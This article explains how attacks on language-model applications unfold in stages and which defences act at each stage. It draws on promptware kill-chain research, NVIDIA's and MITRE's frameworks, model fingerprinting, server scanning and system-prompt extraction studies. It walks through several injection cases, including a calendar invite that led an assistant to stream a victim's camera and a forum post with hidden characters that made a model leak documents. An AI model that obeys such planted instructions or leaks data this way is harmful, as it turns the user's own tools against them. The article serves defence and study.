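# Defences against attacks on AI systems at each stage of an attack, including reconnaissance

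## How does an attack on an AI system unfold, step by step?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make software that relies on a machine-learning model work against the people who run or use it. Some attackers corrupt the data a model learns from, or alter an image so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier mislabels it. Attacks on large language models, which are now built into email programs, search engines and coding tools, often need only text. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In *SoK*, a survey of how people construct such attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) call prompt injection the dominant security risk for language-model applications.

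The earliest attacks took a single step, in which a user typed something clever and a chatbot gave a reply its makers had forbidden. Later attackers study a target, plant text where its model will find it, wait for someone else to trigger it, and sometimes keep control for weeks. Security specialists describe such sequences with a kill chain, a model that divides an attack into stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published one in 2011 for break-ins to ordinary computer networks, and several groups have since adapted the idea to AI.

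### What the model has in front of it

Before each reply, an AI assistant's application assembles the model's context, a text much longer than the conversation the user sees. The context begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might set out a shop's returns policy and forbid the model to discuss competitors. The user's message follows. Many applications then search a store of documents and add whatever looks relevant to the question, a technique called retrieval. An agent (a language model that can take actions by calling tools, such as sending email or running code) also receives the result of each tool call as text, and some applications add notes from earlier conversations.

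Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents and tool results. Developers want the model to obey s and u and to treat d only as material to work on. The companies that sell models publish a finer ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's message, while web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and messages from other agents have no authority, however official they sound. These companies disagree about some details, such as how much weight the model's own earlier replies should have.

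Nothing inside the model enforces this ranking. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and it has no separate categories for instructions and data. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is the command, so that the database never runs the rest. Language models have no equivalent. David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting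 on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fully repair a language model and should work on making attacks rarer and less damaging.

Applications use tags to label parts of the context, such as the user's words or a tool's output, but these labels have only a weak effect on how models represent the text internally. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by training simple classifiers on the activity inside a model as it processed identical passages of web text inside different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside the tags for tool output. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the classifiers would have identified nearly all of it as tool output. Instead, in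 four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, they gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The wording had more influence than the tags, so a command on a web page can pass for a user's request inside the model simply because it is phrased like one. Ye and colleagues did not test larger models, where the figures may differ.

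### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, while in an indirect one, the attacker plants them in content that the model will process for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

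In Damianakis and Psounis's formal description, the attacker inserts a text x into u (direct) or into one of the segments of d (indirect), and looks for the x that maximises the probability that the model's response serves the attacker's objective. It is a probability because a model can answer the same input differently each time. There are 10^250 possible texts of just 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so no defender can list all the bad ones.

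A direct injection usually affects only the attacker's own session. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an indirect injection scales without further work, because a single poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and audio for models that accept both.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, which blurs a useful distinction. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what it was trained or told to refuse. Someone who gets a shop's assistant to recommend a competitor, or a translation tool to write computer code, has carried out an injection and broken only the application's rules; no model maker trains a model to refuse such things in general. Conversely, a user who coaxes forbidden material out of a bare model with no system prompt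 has jailbroken it, but there were no application instructions to override. (Both cases come from Damianakis and Psounis.)

Specialists disagree on exactly where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. Damianakis and Psounis reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on the safety training a model's maker gave it. Brodt and colleagues also use it for attacks that get around prohibitions in the system prompt. They separate the two terms by what each achieves, although one message can easily achieve both. Injection is complete once the attacker's text is in the context, while jailbreaking lifts a restriction that would otherwise stop the model from acting on that text.

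### Three ways of dividing an attack into stages

Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi call a prompt that behaves like malicious software "promptware", and divide a promptware attack into seven stages. The first two are initial access (the injection) and privilege escalation (the jailbreak). An attacker can skip the jailbreak if the model would follow the injected instructions without it. In the third stage, which they call reconnaissance, the injected prompt makes the model reveal which files, databases and other agents it can access and what actions it can take.

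In the fourth stage, persistence, the malicious instructions survive beyond the session in which they arrived. Sometimes they sit in an email or document and take effect only when the application retrieves it. In a stronger form of persistence, they enter the application's long-term memory, which it loads into every later conversation. If the application also fetches material from the internet, persistence makes possible a fifth stage, command and control, in which the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system. During lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices. In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker does the intended harm, such as stealing data, making a fraudulent payment or running their own code. How severe this harm can be depends on what the application has permission to do.

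*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a short essay by the same four people under the same title, illustrates the model with an attack on Google's assistant. Researchers, acting as the attackers, put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, and the instructions led it to open the video-calling program Zoom and stream the victim's camera. The invitation stayed in the calendar, which gave the attack persistence, and the jump from the assistant to Zoom was lateral movement. The researchers needed neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

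NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (September 2025) describes a shorter chain of five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It divides the arrival of an injection into two stages. In the poison stage, the attacker places malicious input somewhere the model will eventually process it. The hijack stage begins when the model processes that input and its output starts to serve the attacker, which may be days later. For agents, the framework adds a loop called "iterate/pivot", in which an attacker uses one hijacked agent to poison more sources, replace the agent's goals, or have it fetch new instructions on each round.

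*ATLAS* (2020), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a broader catalogue that covers attacks on AI systems of all kinds, including image classifiers and other models that make predictions. MITRE keeps adding to it. The July 2026 release sorts attackers' methods, which MITRE calls techniques, under 16 "tactics", or attacker goals: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Collection, Lateral Movement, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Two tactics that now seem basic were added fairly recently, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025.

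The three models line up only roughly:

| What the attacker does | Brodt and colleagues | NVIDIA | MITRE (nearest tactics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the target from outside | (no stage) | Recon | Reconnaissance |
| Gathers resources and tailors the attack | (no stage) | (no stage) | Resource Development, AI Attack Staging |
| Gets instructions in | Initial access | Poison | Initial Access |
| Takes over the model's behaviour | Privilege escalation | Hijack | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
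| Looks around from inside | Reconnaissance | (no stage) | Discovery |
| Stays | Persistence | Persist | Persistence |
| Sends new orders | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | Command and Control |
| Spreads | Lateral movement | Iterate/pivot | Lateral Movement |
| Does harm | Actions on objective | Impact | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

MITRE's remaining tactics (AI Model Access, Execution and Credential Access) have no single counterpart in the shorter chains. The models also classify jailbreaking differently. Brodt and colleagues make it a separate stage, while NVIDIA has no stage for it. MITRE treats it as a technique that can serve several tactics, including evading defences, gaining privileges, and turning an agent into a command channel. MITRE also makes evasion a separate tactic, whereas Brodt and colleagues spread it across their other stages.

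Attacks need not follow any of these sequences in order. Brodt and colleagues expect attackers to skip stages, merge them, or run several at once, and offer their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Defenders can use it to find more than one place to intervene, and they are given countermeasures for every stage except reconnaissance.

### Reconnaissance before entry, discovery after it

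MITRE defines reconnaissance as gathering information that an adversary can use to "plan future operations", and has a separate tactic, Discovery, for "post-compromise information-gathering". NVIDIA also puts recon before everything else. At this stage, the attacker wants to know how outside data can reach the model, which tools and open-source libraries the application uses, where its guardrails (the filters and checks around the model) sit and how they work, and what kind of memory it has. In their work on promptware, Brodt, Schneier and their co-authors use "reconnaissance" for the information an injected prompt gathers once it is inside the system, though they note that reconnaissance in classical malware typically comes before initial access. It is simplest to follow MITRE and use "reconnaissance" for studying a target before entry and "discovery" for gathering information afterwards.

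Before entry, a person, or a program working for one, carries out reconnaissance by reading documentation, sending test messages and studying the errors that come back. After entry, the victim's own model carries it out, with whatever access the victim's application has. A defence against one kind of reconnaissance may do nothing to stop the other. For example, trimming error messages does not stop a hijacked agent from listing the files it can open, and removing the agent's file access does not stop a stranger from reading the company's public documentation.

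Reconnaissance can also replace discovery. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers in many promptware attacks work out the later steps in advance for one particular application, so the prompt doesn't need a discovery step. This requires prior knowledge of the application. Discovery matters more when the attacker does not know which assistant will read the text, as when someone poisons a public website.

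The two are hard to separate when an attacker can open an account. Someone who signs up for a service and injects prompts into their own session is, strictly speaking, already inside it. But if they are doing so to learn how the service behaves and later attack other customers, it is reconnaissance with respect to those customers. NVIDIA notes that direct injection has limited impact but is useful for this kind of probing.

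### A poisoned forum post

A worked example from NVIDIA shows how much an attack can depend on preparation. The target is an application that answers questions using retrieved documents. One model converts text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, a second ranks the search results, and a third, a language model, writes the answer. The documents are stored in a vector database, which is built for this kind of search.

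The attacker starts by reading the open-source documentation, which may describe known weaknesses in the components, and the application's user guide, which suggests that the database holds valuable information behind access controls. The attacker then uses the application, profiles the model's behaviour, provokes errors that might reveal the underlying software, and tests which kinds of injected content have an effect. The attacker learns from this that the application collects comments from a public developer forum, that its web page accepts certain styling changes that could carry data out, and that it does not strip a class of characters that people cannot see on screen but the model still processes.

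In the next stage, poisoning, the attacker writes a forum post with a prompt injection hidden in those invisible characters, and an automated process copies the post into the vector database. Nothing further happens until a different user, one with legitimate access, asks a question on a related topic. The search returns the attacker's post together with internal documents, and the application places all of them in the same context. This hijacks the model, which follows the hidden instructions and encodes the related documents into its answer in a form that makes a browser contact an outside server. When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends the data to that server.

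Persistence takes no extra effort from the attacker, since the post can trigger the same theft for as long as it remains in the database. It is also in place before the hijack, although NVIDIA lists it afterwards. The iterate/pivot loop does not occur, because this application follows a fixed sequence of steps and the model does not choose what to do next.

Described as promptware, the same attack would have fewer stages: initial access through the forum, perhaps privilege escalation, persistence in the database, and the theft. The attacker found the forum feed, the styling weakness and the invisible characters by studying the application beforehand, but the promptware "reconnaissance" column would stay empty because the injected prompt does not explore the system itself.

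### How many stages do attacks go through?

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By the counts in their summary table, 22 of the 36 involved four or more stages. Thirteen involved four and nine involved five, the most in any case. Of the rest, eleven involved three stages and three involved two. Some totals in the paper's prose are lower, and they do not agree with each other.

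| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The share of cases with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of twelve in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Lateral movement accounts for part of the rise, appearing in none of the cases from 2023, three from 2024 and eight from the last period. Only two cases used prompts alone for command and control. In one of them, from October 2024, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new orders from a page that the attacker controlled. In other cases, attackers used an injection to run code on the victim's machine and then installed conventional malware, after which they no longer needed the language model.

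The trend warrants caution because the authors chose prominent cases, and many of these are demonstrations by security researchers, who have a strong incentive to show something more elaborate than the last demonstration. The coding is also generous in places. Three of the four-stage cases are counted as including privilege escalation because the application called a tool or retrieved a document automatically, which most people would not call a jailbreak. Without that stage, these three would have fewer than four stages, leaving 19 cases with four or more.

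An attack with more stages does not necessarily do more harm. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. That attack had three stages and caused the first real financial loss on the list. Morris II, an email worm, had five stages but was a research demonstration.

Only one of the 36 cases, a study from August 2024, shows discovery. The survey has no column for what attackers learned before entry, so the low count does not show that they rarely study their targets. One entry suggests how much they can learn beforehand. Researchers bought an expired web domain for five dollars to get customer data out of Agentforce, an AI agent product from the software company Salesforce. The purchase was useful only because Salesforce's system still had the domain on its list of trusted addresses, and the researchers had to know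 this before they could use it.

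## Which defences act at which stage?

Published defences against attacks on language-model applications cluster at the start of an attack, where they try to stop an injected instruction from taking hold, and at the end, where they limit the harm a hijacked model can do. Brodt and colleagues provide the fullest map of defences to stages, sorting defences into 21 classes, assigning each class to one or more stages and rating its costs. NVIDIA lists defensive priorities for each stage of its own attack chain, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue links 37 countermeasures to the attack techniques each should hinder. The three lists overlap considerably but seem to contradict each other on reconnaissance.

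### What a defence does and where it sits

Brodt and colleagues first sort defences by effect. Prevention rules a threat out, mitigation makes a successful attack less likely, and remediation limits the damage after a compromise. Because "mitigation" can also mean defence in general, the terms "prevent", "reduce" and "repair" are clearer. Of the 21 classes of defence, fifteen reduce, three repair and two prevent. The remaining class uses a separate program to enforce rules on what the model may say and do. It prevents attacks if the rules are strict and otherwise makes them less likely to succeed.

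Running an agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, for example, prevents them from affecting anything outside it. A filter that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text only reduces the risk, because it misses some. A canary token is a unique string planted among sensitive data. If the string appears in outgoing traffic, the defender knows that data has leaked. This counts as repair, because the model has already read the data by then.

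These types are not sharply defined. Canary tokens repair nothing unless someone acts on the alarm. Behavioural monitoring, which flags an agent that departs from its normal pattern, also detects a compromise after it has happened, but Brodt and colleagues class it as reducing.

Their other scheme sorts defences by place:

- **Model:** developers retrain or fine-tune the model itself (one class).
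- **Input and output:** software checks or rewrites text on its way into or out of the model (four classes).
- **Architecture:** developers change how the application divides up work, data and permissions (eleven classes).
- **Outside the application:** the surrounding infrastructure isolates, resets or watches it (four classes).

The last class, filtering stored documents, can be part of the architecture or sit outside the application. Where a defence sits largely determines who can install it. A business that rents a model from another company usually depends on that company to retrain it, but the business can filter the text and can redesign and isolate its own application.

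Where a defence sits also varies with the stage it acts at. Four of the five classes that change the model or handle its input and output act against entry or jailbreaks. Twelve of the thirteen classes that Brodt and colleagues discuss under later stages change the architecture or work outside the application. Early on, defenders try to influence how the model treats a piece of text. Later, they accept that the model may obey the attacker and limit what the attacker can do through it. Brodt and colleagues, like NVIDIA, advise developers to assume that some injections will get in, which means building much of the defence around the model instead of inside it.

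### Three kinds of cost

Brodt and colleagues rate each class as low, medium or high on three costs:

| Cost | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | The application keeps all its functions | Users face extra steps or delays | The application loses functions |
| Deployment effort | Developers change only prompts or the handling of text | Developers change the agent's control flow | Developers redesign the application or retrain the model |
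| Maintenance | Neither new features nor new attacks require updates | New features require updates | New attacks require updates |

Few defences are easy to install and maintain without limiting what the application can do. Input filters are easy to install and leave the application's functions alone, but they need regular updates as attackers change their methods. Separating instructions from data, for instance by giving untrusted content to a second model, needs less upkeep but requires a redesign and restricts what the application can do. Safety training puts a heavy burden on developers but none on users. Training on known attacks goes out of date when new ones appear, but Brodt and colleagues think that training a model to rank instructions by their source does not.

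Three classes of defence rate low on all three measures of overhead, apart from one variant that needs some training, but none of them prevents an attack. One class marks up the prompt to help the model tell instructions from data, another alters the prompt so that a finely tuned jailbreak is less likely to work, and the third uses canary tokens.

These ratings are the judgements of four researchers, and they leave out some practical drawbacks. Input filters are rated as having a low impact on usability because they remove no function, but a filter that blocks harmless messages also gets in people's way, and the scheme does not record false positive rates. It also does not record how much computing a defence needs, which could be substantial for one that queries several models before each action.

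A low maintenance rating can also mislead, because it means that nobody has to update the defence, not that the defence keeps working. Marking up the prompt gets this rating, although Ye and colleagues found that tags around a passage had only a weak effect on how models represented it.

### The defences stage by stage

The following table condenses the survey, using "discovery" for the stage that Brodt and colleagues call reconnaissance.

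| Stage | Prevents | Reduces | Repairs | Chief cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Separate processing of instructions and data | Input filters; plans fixed in advance | None | Separation needs a redesign and removes functions; filters need constant updating |
| Jailbreak | None | Safety training; altered prompts; marked-up prompts; agreement among several agents; fixed input formats | None | Training means changing the model; the prompt methods are cheap |
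| Discovery | None | None | None | None |
| Persistence | None | Separate search for safety-critical documents; user approval; filtering of stored documents | Frequent resets | Resets interrupt users' work and need new infrastructure |
| Command and control | None | Input filters | None | Constant updating |
| Lateral movement | None | Least privilege for tools; isolation of sensitive data | Detection of self-copying text | Least privilege needs a redesign; the other two need frequent updating |
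| Harmful action | Sandboxes; strict rules | Looser rules; checks against authorised goals; behavioural monitoring; limits on the data an agent receives; user approval | Canary tokens | Sandboxes remove functions and need new infrastructure |

Some defences work at several stages. Input filters can also catch malicious text before an application stores it, and user approval can protect both long-term memory and actions such as payments. Brodt and colleagues count three defences for command and control, but they name only input filters when they discuss the individual classes.

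The table also groups defences that address different problems within the same stage. Under persistence, the separate search addresses instructions stored in documents that the application later retrieves, while user approval addresses attempts to add instructions to the application's memory. Under lateral movement, least privilege and data isolation limit spread within one device. Only the detection of self-copying text addresses spread to other people's devices, and it starts to help after the first infection.

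### Where the work has gone

Brodt and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on entry and jailbreaks and paid much less attention to lateral movement, command and control, and harmful actions. Their 21 classes fit this conclusion poorly, since three are for entry, five for jailbreaks and seven for harmful actions. The works they cite in describing the classes fit it better, since 24 of the 37 concern the first two stages and 19 concern jailbreaks alone. They chose these works as illustrations, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the field.

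How much this imbalance matters depends on how many attacks reach each stage. All 36 cases in the survey included an entry and a harmful action, while 17 included persistence and only two used prompts for command and control. A defence against harmful actions would therefore have been relevant in every case, including those where the attacker got in by an unforeseen route, whereas a defence against prompt-based command and control would have been relevant in only two.

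They also conclude that strong prevention reduces usability. This conclusion rests on very few classes of defence. Separate processing and sandboxes, the two that simply prevent attacks, both reduce usability a lot, while the effect of enforced rules depends on how strict they are. There is still good reason to expect the pattern, because a defence that makes an action impossible for an attacker usually makes it impossible for the user too. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot leak data by email, but it also cannot answer the user's messages. However, a defence can reduce usability without providing strong prevention. Frequent resets are also rated as reducing usability a lot, but they do not prevent the original injection.

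### Are there any defences against reconnaissance?

According to Brodt and colleagues, the stage they call reconnaissance "lacks mitigations". NVIDIA, on the other hand, gives four priorities for stopping it:

- Let only authorised people use the system.
- Remove revealing details from error messages and other outputs, including the system prompt, the names of components and information about guardrails.
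- Watch for unusual inputs or patterns of access that suggest probing.
- Train the model to resist requests for sensitive information, as well as attacks developed on other models.

MITRE's data file for July 2026 lists eight main techniques under Reconnaissance, and only three of its 37 countermeasures link to any of them. For six techniques, including searching technical publications and the target's own websites, the only countermeasure is to limit the public release of information. MITRE suggests that organisations consider withholding researchers' names and the structure of departments as well as technical details. Of the other two techniques, one has no countermeasure and the other, probing exposed services, has two. One is to make users identify themselves and to monitor their queries, and the other is to separate an agent's components so that an exposed one does not reveal the rest.

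Most of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "reconnaissance". NVIDIA's priorities and MITRE's Reconnaissance list cover reconnaissance by outsiders, whereas Brodt and colleagues mean reconnaissance by an injected prompt that is already inside the system. Their finding is therefore not evidence about whether a company can hide its documentation or notice a stranger's test messages.

MITRE's Discovery tactic, which has nine main techniques, is a fairer comparison. Eleven countermeasures link to at least one of these techniques, but two of the techniques have none. This seems to contradict Brodt and colleagues, who found no defence at all.

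But the contradiction is smaller than it seems, because MITRE's Discovery category includes much that an outsider can do. One technique is to work out which family a model belongs to, and the countermeasures include limiting the number of queries and giving less precise outputs, which make sense against someone who sends many test inputs. In one case study, researchers examined the code of Claude Code Action, a tool through which Anthropic's model Claude responds to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. They identified the agent's tools and the events that would trigger it before they wrote and planted an injection. MITRE files both identification steps under Discovery, even though they came before any compromise.

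An injected prompt, by contrast, works through the victim's own session, where the model already has the system prompt and a list of tools in its context. Logins do not keep it out, and encrypting stored files does not hide what the application has already loaded. Output filters are the most useful of MITRE's countermeasures here because they can block a response that reveals hidden instructions or tool names, but they may not stop a hijacked agent from using that information without displaying it.

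The discovery of an agent's configuration (its tools, services and workflows) is the technique most like the one Brodt and colleagues describe. MITRE's only advice against it is to publish less, which might keep an attacker from preparing well but cannot hide an agent's tools from the agent. The two sources therefore nearly agree on the central case.

MITRE and Brodt and colleagues do differ on output filters, which only MITRE counts as a defence against discovery. Brodt and colleagues' survey also assigns some useful defences to lateral movement or harmful action, although they limit what an attacker can discover through an injected prompt. These are least privilege, isolating sensitive data and restricting the data an agent receives. "No mitigation" is therefore too strong if it means that nothing helps, but the survey contains no class of defence designed mainly against discovery.

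### Hiding a weakness or removing it

NVIDIA and MITRE also differ over what to do about outsiders:

| Measure | NVIDIA, recon | MITRE, Reconnaissance | MITRE, Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish less about the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict who can use it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reveal less in responses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train the model to withhold information | Yes | No | No |
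| Limit the number of queries | No | No | Yes |
| Separate an agent's components | No | Yes | No |
| Protect stored models and prompts | No | No | Yes |

MITRE's Reconnaissance list mainly covers what an organisation publishes, while NVIDIA's covers how the running application behaves. Some of the gaps again arise because a measure is listed under a different stage. For example, MITRE recommends training models not to reveal their system prompts, but links that advice to a technique under Exfiltration. A defender who relied on only one list would miss measures that the others contain.

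NVIDIA proposes mitigations for poisoning, hijacking, persistence and impact, but none for reconnaissance. In its example of the poisoned forum post, the mitigations for these later stages still address all three weaknesses that the attacker had found in advance. Developers would clean the forum posts and filter out the invisible characters before storing anything, then remove web addresses from the model's answers and stop the page from contacting untrusted sites.

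Unlike secrecy, these measures would help even against an attacker who already knew about the weaknesses. NVIDIA does not explain why it left reconnaissance out. Its four priorities might still have slowed the attack or made it easier to notice. Monitoring, for instance, could have picked up the attacker's experiments with different kinds of injected content. Cleaner error messages would probably have helped less, because the attacker made the important discoveries by reading documentation and testing the application. None of the four priorities covers published documentation, though MITRE's advice does.

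### Aimed at a stage, or effective there?

A defence's place on such a map shows which part of an attack it is meant to interrupt, but not how often it succeeds. Brodt and colleagues say in their introduction that they will evaluate the effectiveness of the defences, but none of their criteria measures it, so a class of defences can rate well and still fail against most attackers.

For example, an application can fix its plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted content, so that an injected instruction cannot add new tools to the plan. Brodt and colleagues rate this defence as needing little maintenance because new attacks do not require new protective logic. The same paper also describes an attack that gets around it with instructions that lie dormant until a later exchange.

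MITRE's links need similar caution. In many descriptions, MITRE says only that a countermeasure "can" limit or prevent something, and some include warnings. For example, MITRE notes that limits on queries may not protect against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline copy of the model. The countermeasure with the most links is the AI red team, a group that attacks an organisation's own systems to find their weaknesses. MITRE added it in July 2026 and links it to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, none under Reconnaissance or Discovery. But a red team doesn't block attacks itself, so its value depends on whether anyone fixes the weaknesses it finds.

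*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users of the catalogue separate emerging threats from mature ones. The filter uses a rating of whether an attack technique is merely feasible, has worked in a demonstration or has occurred in a real attack. MITRE's countermeasures have no such rating, so the catalogue doesn't distinguish a defence that has been used for years from a plausible suggestion.

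Gaps in the catalogue are also hard to interpret, because a technique without a linked countermeasure may have no known defence, or contributors may not have written one up yet. Cunningham and Dotter report that an industry collaboration that began in 2024 added more than ten countermeasures, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

Defenders of ordinary computer networks have met the same problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on such networks. They often colour in a chart of its techniques to show which ones they can detect. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense now offers a method that also measures how fully a defender has implemented each detection and how good it is. For AI systems, the corresponding evidence has to come from tests in which attackers know about a defence and try to get past it.

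## What can attackers find out before they attack, and how much does it help them?

Attackers can do reconnaissance in three main ways: reading public material, scanning the internet for exposed servers, and querying the live system. Reading leaves almost no trace, while scanning leaves entries in server logs, which defenders may not read. Defenders who keep records can see every query to a live system, but many of these queries look like ordinary use.

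| Form | What the attacker can learn | What it is useful for | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation, code, papers and leaked prompts | Tools, rules, software components, filters, routes by which outside text enters | Choosing where to plant an injection and fitting it to the application | Almost nothing |
| Scanning the internet | Which servers are running, their software versions and models, whether they need a password | Finding targets, or using someone else's model for free | Requests in the server's logs |
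| Questioning the live system | Model family, system prompt, tools, which inputs get past the filters | Tailoring an attack and choosing a model to practise on | The questions themselves |

### Reading what is already public

For many products, the most useful document to an attacker is the system prompt, and often somebody has already extracted and published it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes public GitHub collections of system prompts from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit, with details of how these products call their tools. If a product is open source, its prompt is part of the published code.

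A coding agent's prompt typically lists its tools, the format for calling them, the actions that need the user's approval and the requests it should refuse. An attacker who reads it learns which rules an injection will have to get around. Documentation and code fill in what the prompt leaves out, especially how outside text reaches the model. Researchers who attacked Claude Code Action learned this from its code. Papers about a defence can also help attackers if they explain how it works in enough detail to design an attack against it.

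A company can't tell which readers of its manual are attackers and which are customers, and its logs don't record anyone who reads a copy on another site.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Some organisations run language models on their own machines, using programs such as Ollama, and make the server reachable from the internet, often by mistake. Zenity Labs, a security research group, says strangers can find these servers easily because the programs use well-known network ports, several accept requests without a password by default, and standard addresses return the software version and a list of available models. An attacker can collect this information without exploiting any flaw.

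In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries, from a joint scan with the internet-mapping company Censys. According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, the scan lasted 293 days, and about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. It also reported that roughly half of the servers could run code or contact other systems. The figure of 175,108 includes every server seen during the scan, so the number online at any one time may have been much lower.

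Attackers run scans of their own. The security company GreyNoise set up honeypots (decoy servers that record whoever contacts them) imitating Ollama servers, which recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these in eleven days from 28 December, trying at least 73 model endpoints (addresses at which a server offers a particular model) across every major model family. The senders used harmless messages, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, probably to see which model answered without setting off an alarm. Both addresses had long been used to exploit software flaws, and GreyNoise concludes that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. It thinks that security researchers were probably behind a second, smaller campaign in the same records.

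Zenity's more recent data come from decoys for four kinds of AI server. Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, the decoys received about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that only checked whether the server was working or which version it ran. About 31,000 more requests, from about 1,000 addresses, read the list of models. Only 446 requests were prompts asking the model to identify itself, perhaps because such prompts add little for a scanner that can read the list. GreyNoise and Zenity used different decoys, so their figures cannot show whether scanning increased over the year.

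These records are weak evidence about preparation for prompt injection. GreyNoise thinks the attacker it observed wanted misconfigured servers that would give access to commercial models at someone else's expense, and Zenity notes that a capable model can be "a prize in itself". One address in Zenity's data tried 40 different access keys while sending greetings to 31 models, which fits that motive. Also, a company that rents its model from a provider and offers the public only a chat window has no list of models for a scanner to read, so an attacker has to learn about the application by asking it questions.

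### Working out which model is answering

Fingerprinting means identifying the model or software behind a service from how it responds. Asking the model its name is an unreliable way to do this. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could name themselves correctly and that many gave the name of a competitor, usually because their makers had trained them on the competitor's outputs. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt.

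The tool LLMmap identifies a model by sending it eight questions and analysing the pattern of its replies. Some questions are about the model's training or creator, some are requests it should refuse, and others raise contested ethical matters or mix several languages. A good question gets different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts. Wrong answers are therefore useful too, as long as each model is wrong in its own way. A small neural network, trained on examples from known models, then picks the most likely model.

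Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on simulated applications built on 42 model versions. They varied the system prompt and the randomness of the replies, and gave some applications retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. The test used no system prompts or retrieval templates from the training. LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. When they left a model out of the training and only added its profile to the tool's database afterwards, accuracy fell to 81.2%. Accuracy still reached about 90% when the questions were 30 ordinary requests picked at random, such as summarising a paragraph.

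All 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test assumes that the application runs a standard version of one of them. Many companies retrain an open model, which makes it harder to recognise. *LLMmap*'s errors include confusing one of Meta's Llama models with a retrained version of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a different task, tracing 22 modified models to the models they came from. LLMmap ranked the correct original first in only five cases and among the top three in eleven.

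An attacker who knows which model a target uses can practise the attack elsewhere. Pasquini and colleagues set up HuggingChat, an open-source chat application that can search the web, with a small Microsoft model behind it. They used LLMmap to identify the model from eight questions, then refined an injection on their own copy of the model and put it in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved the page, the model recommended an invented cryptocurrency to the user. Such an attacker contacts the target only to identify the model and to carry out the final attack, so the target's owner never sees the trial and error. If the model is not open, the attacker can practise on it through its maker's paid service. The researchers tested only one application and did not compare the tailored attack with an untailored one, so their demonstration does not show how much identifying the model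 helped.

### Extracting the system prompt

If nobody has published a system prompt, an attacker can try to extract it from the model. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested this on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and files and publish in OpenAI's store. They randomly sampled 5% of a collection of 349,000, found 14,904 of the sample still available, and used an automated tool to send each of those a set of prepared prompts. By their count, 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction, although the paper gives 92.9% in one place.

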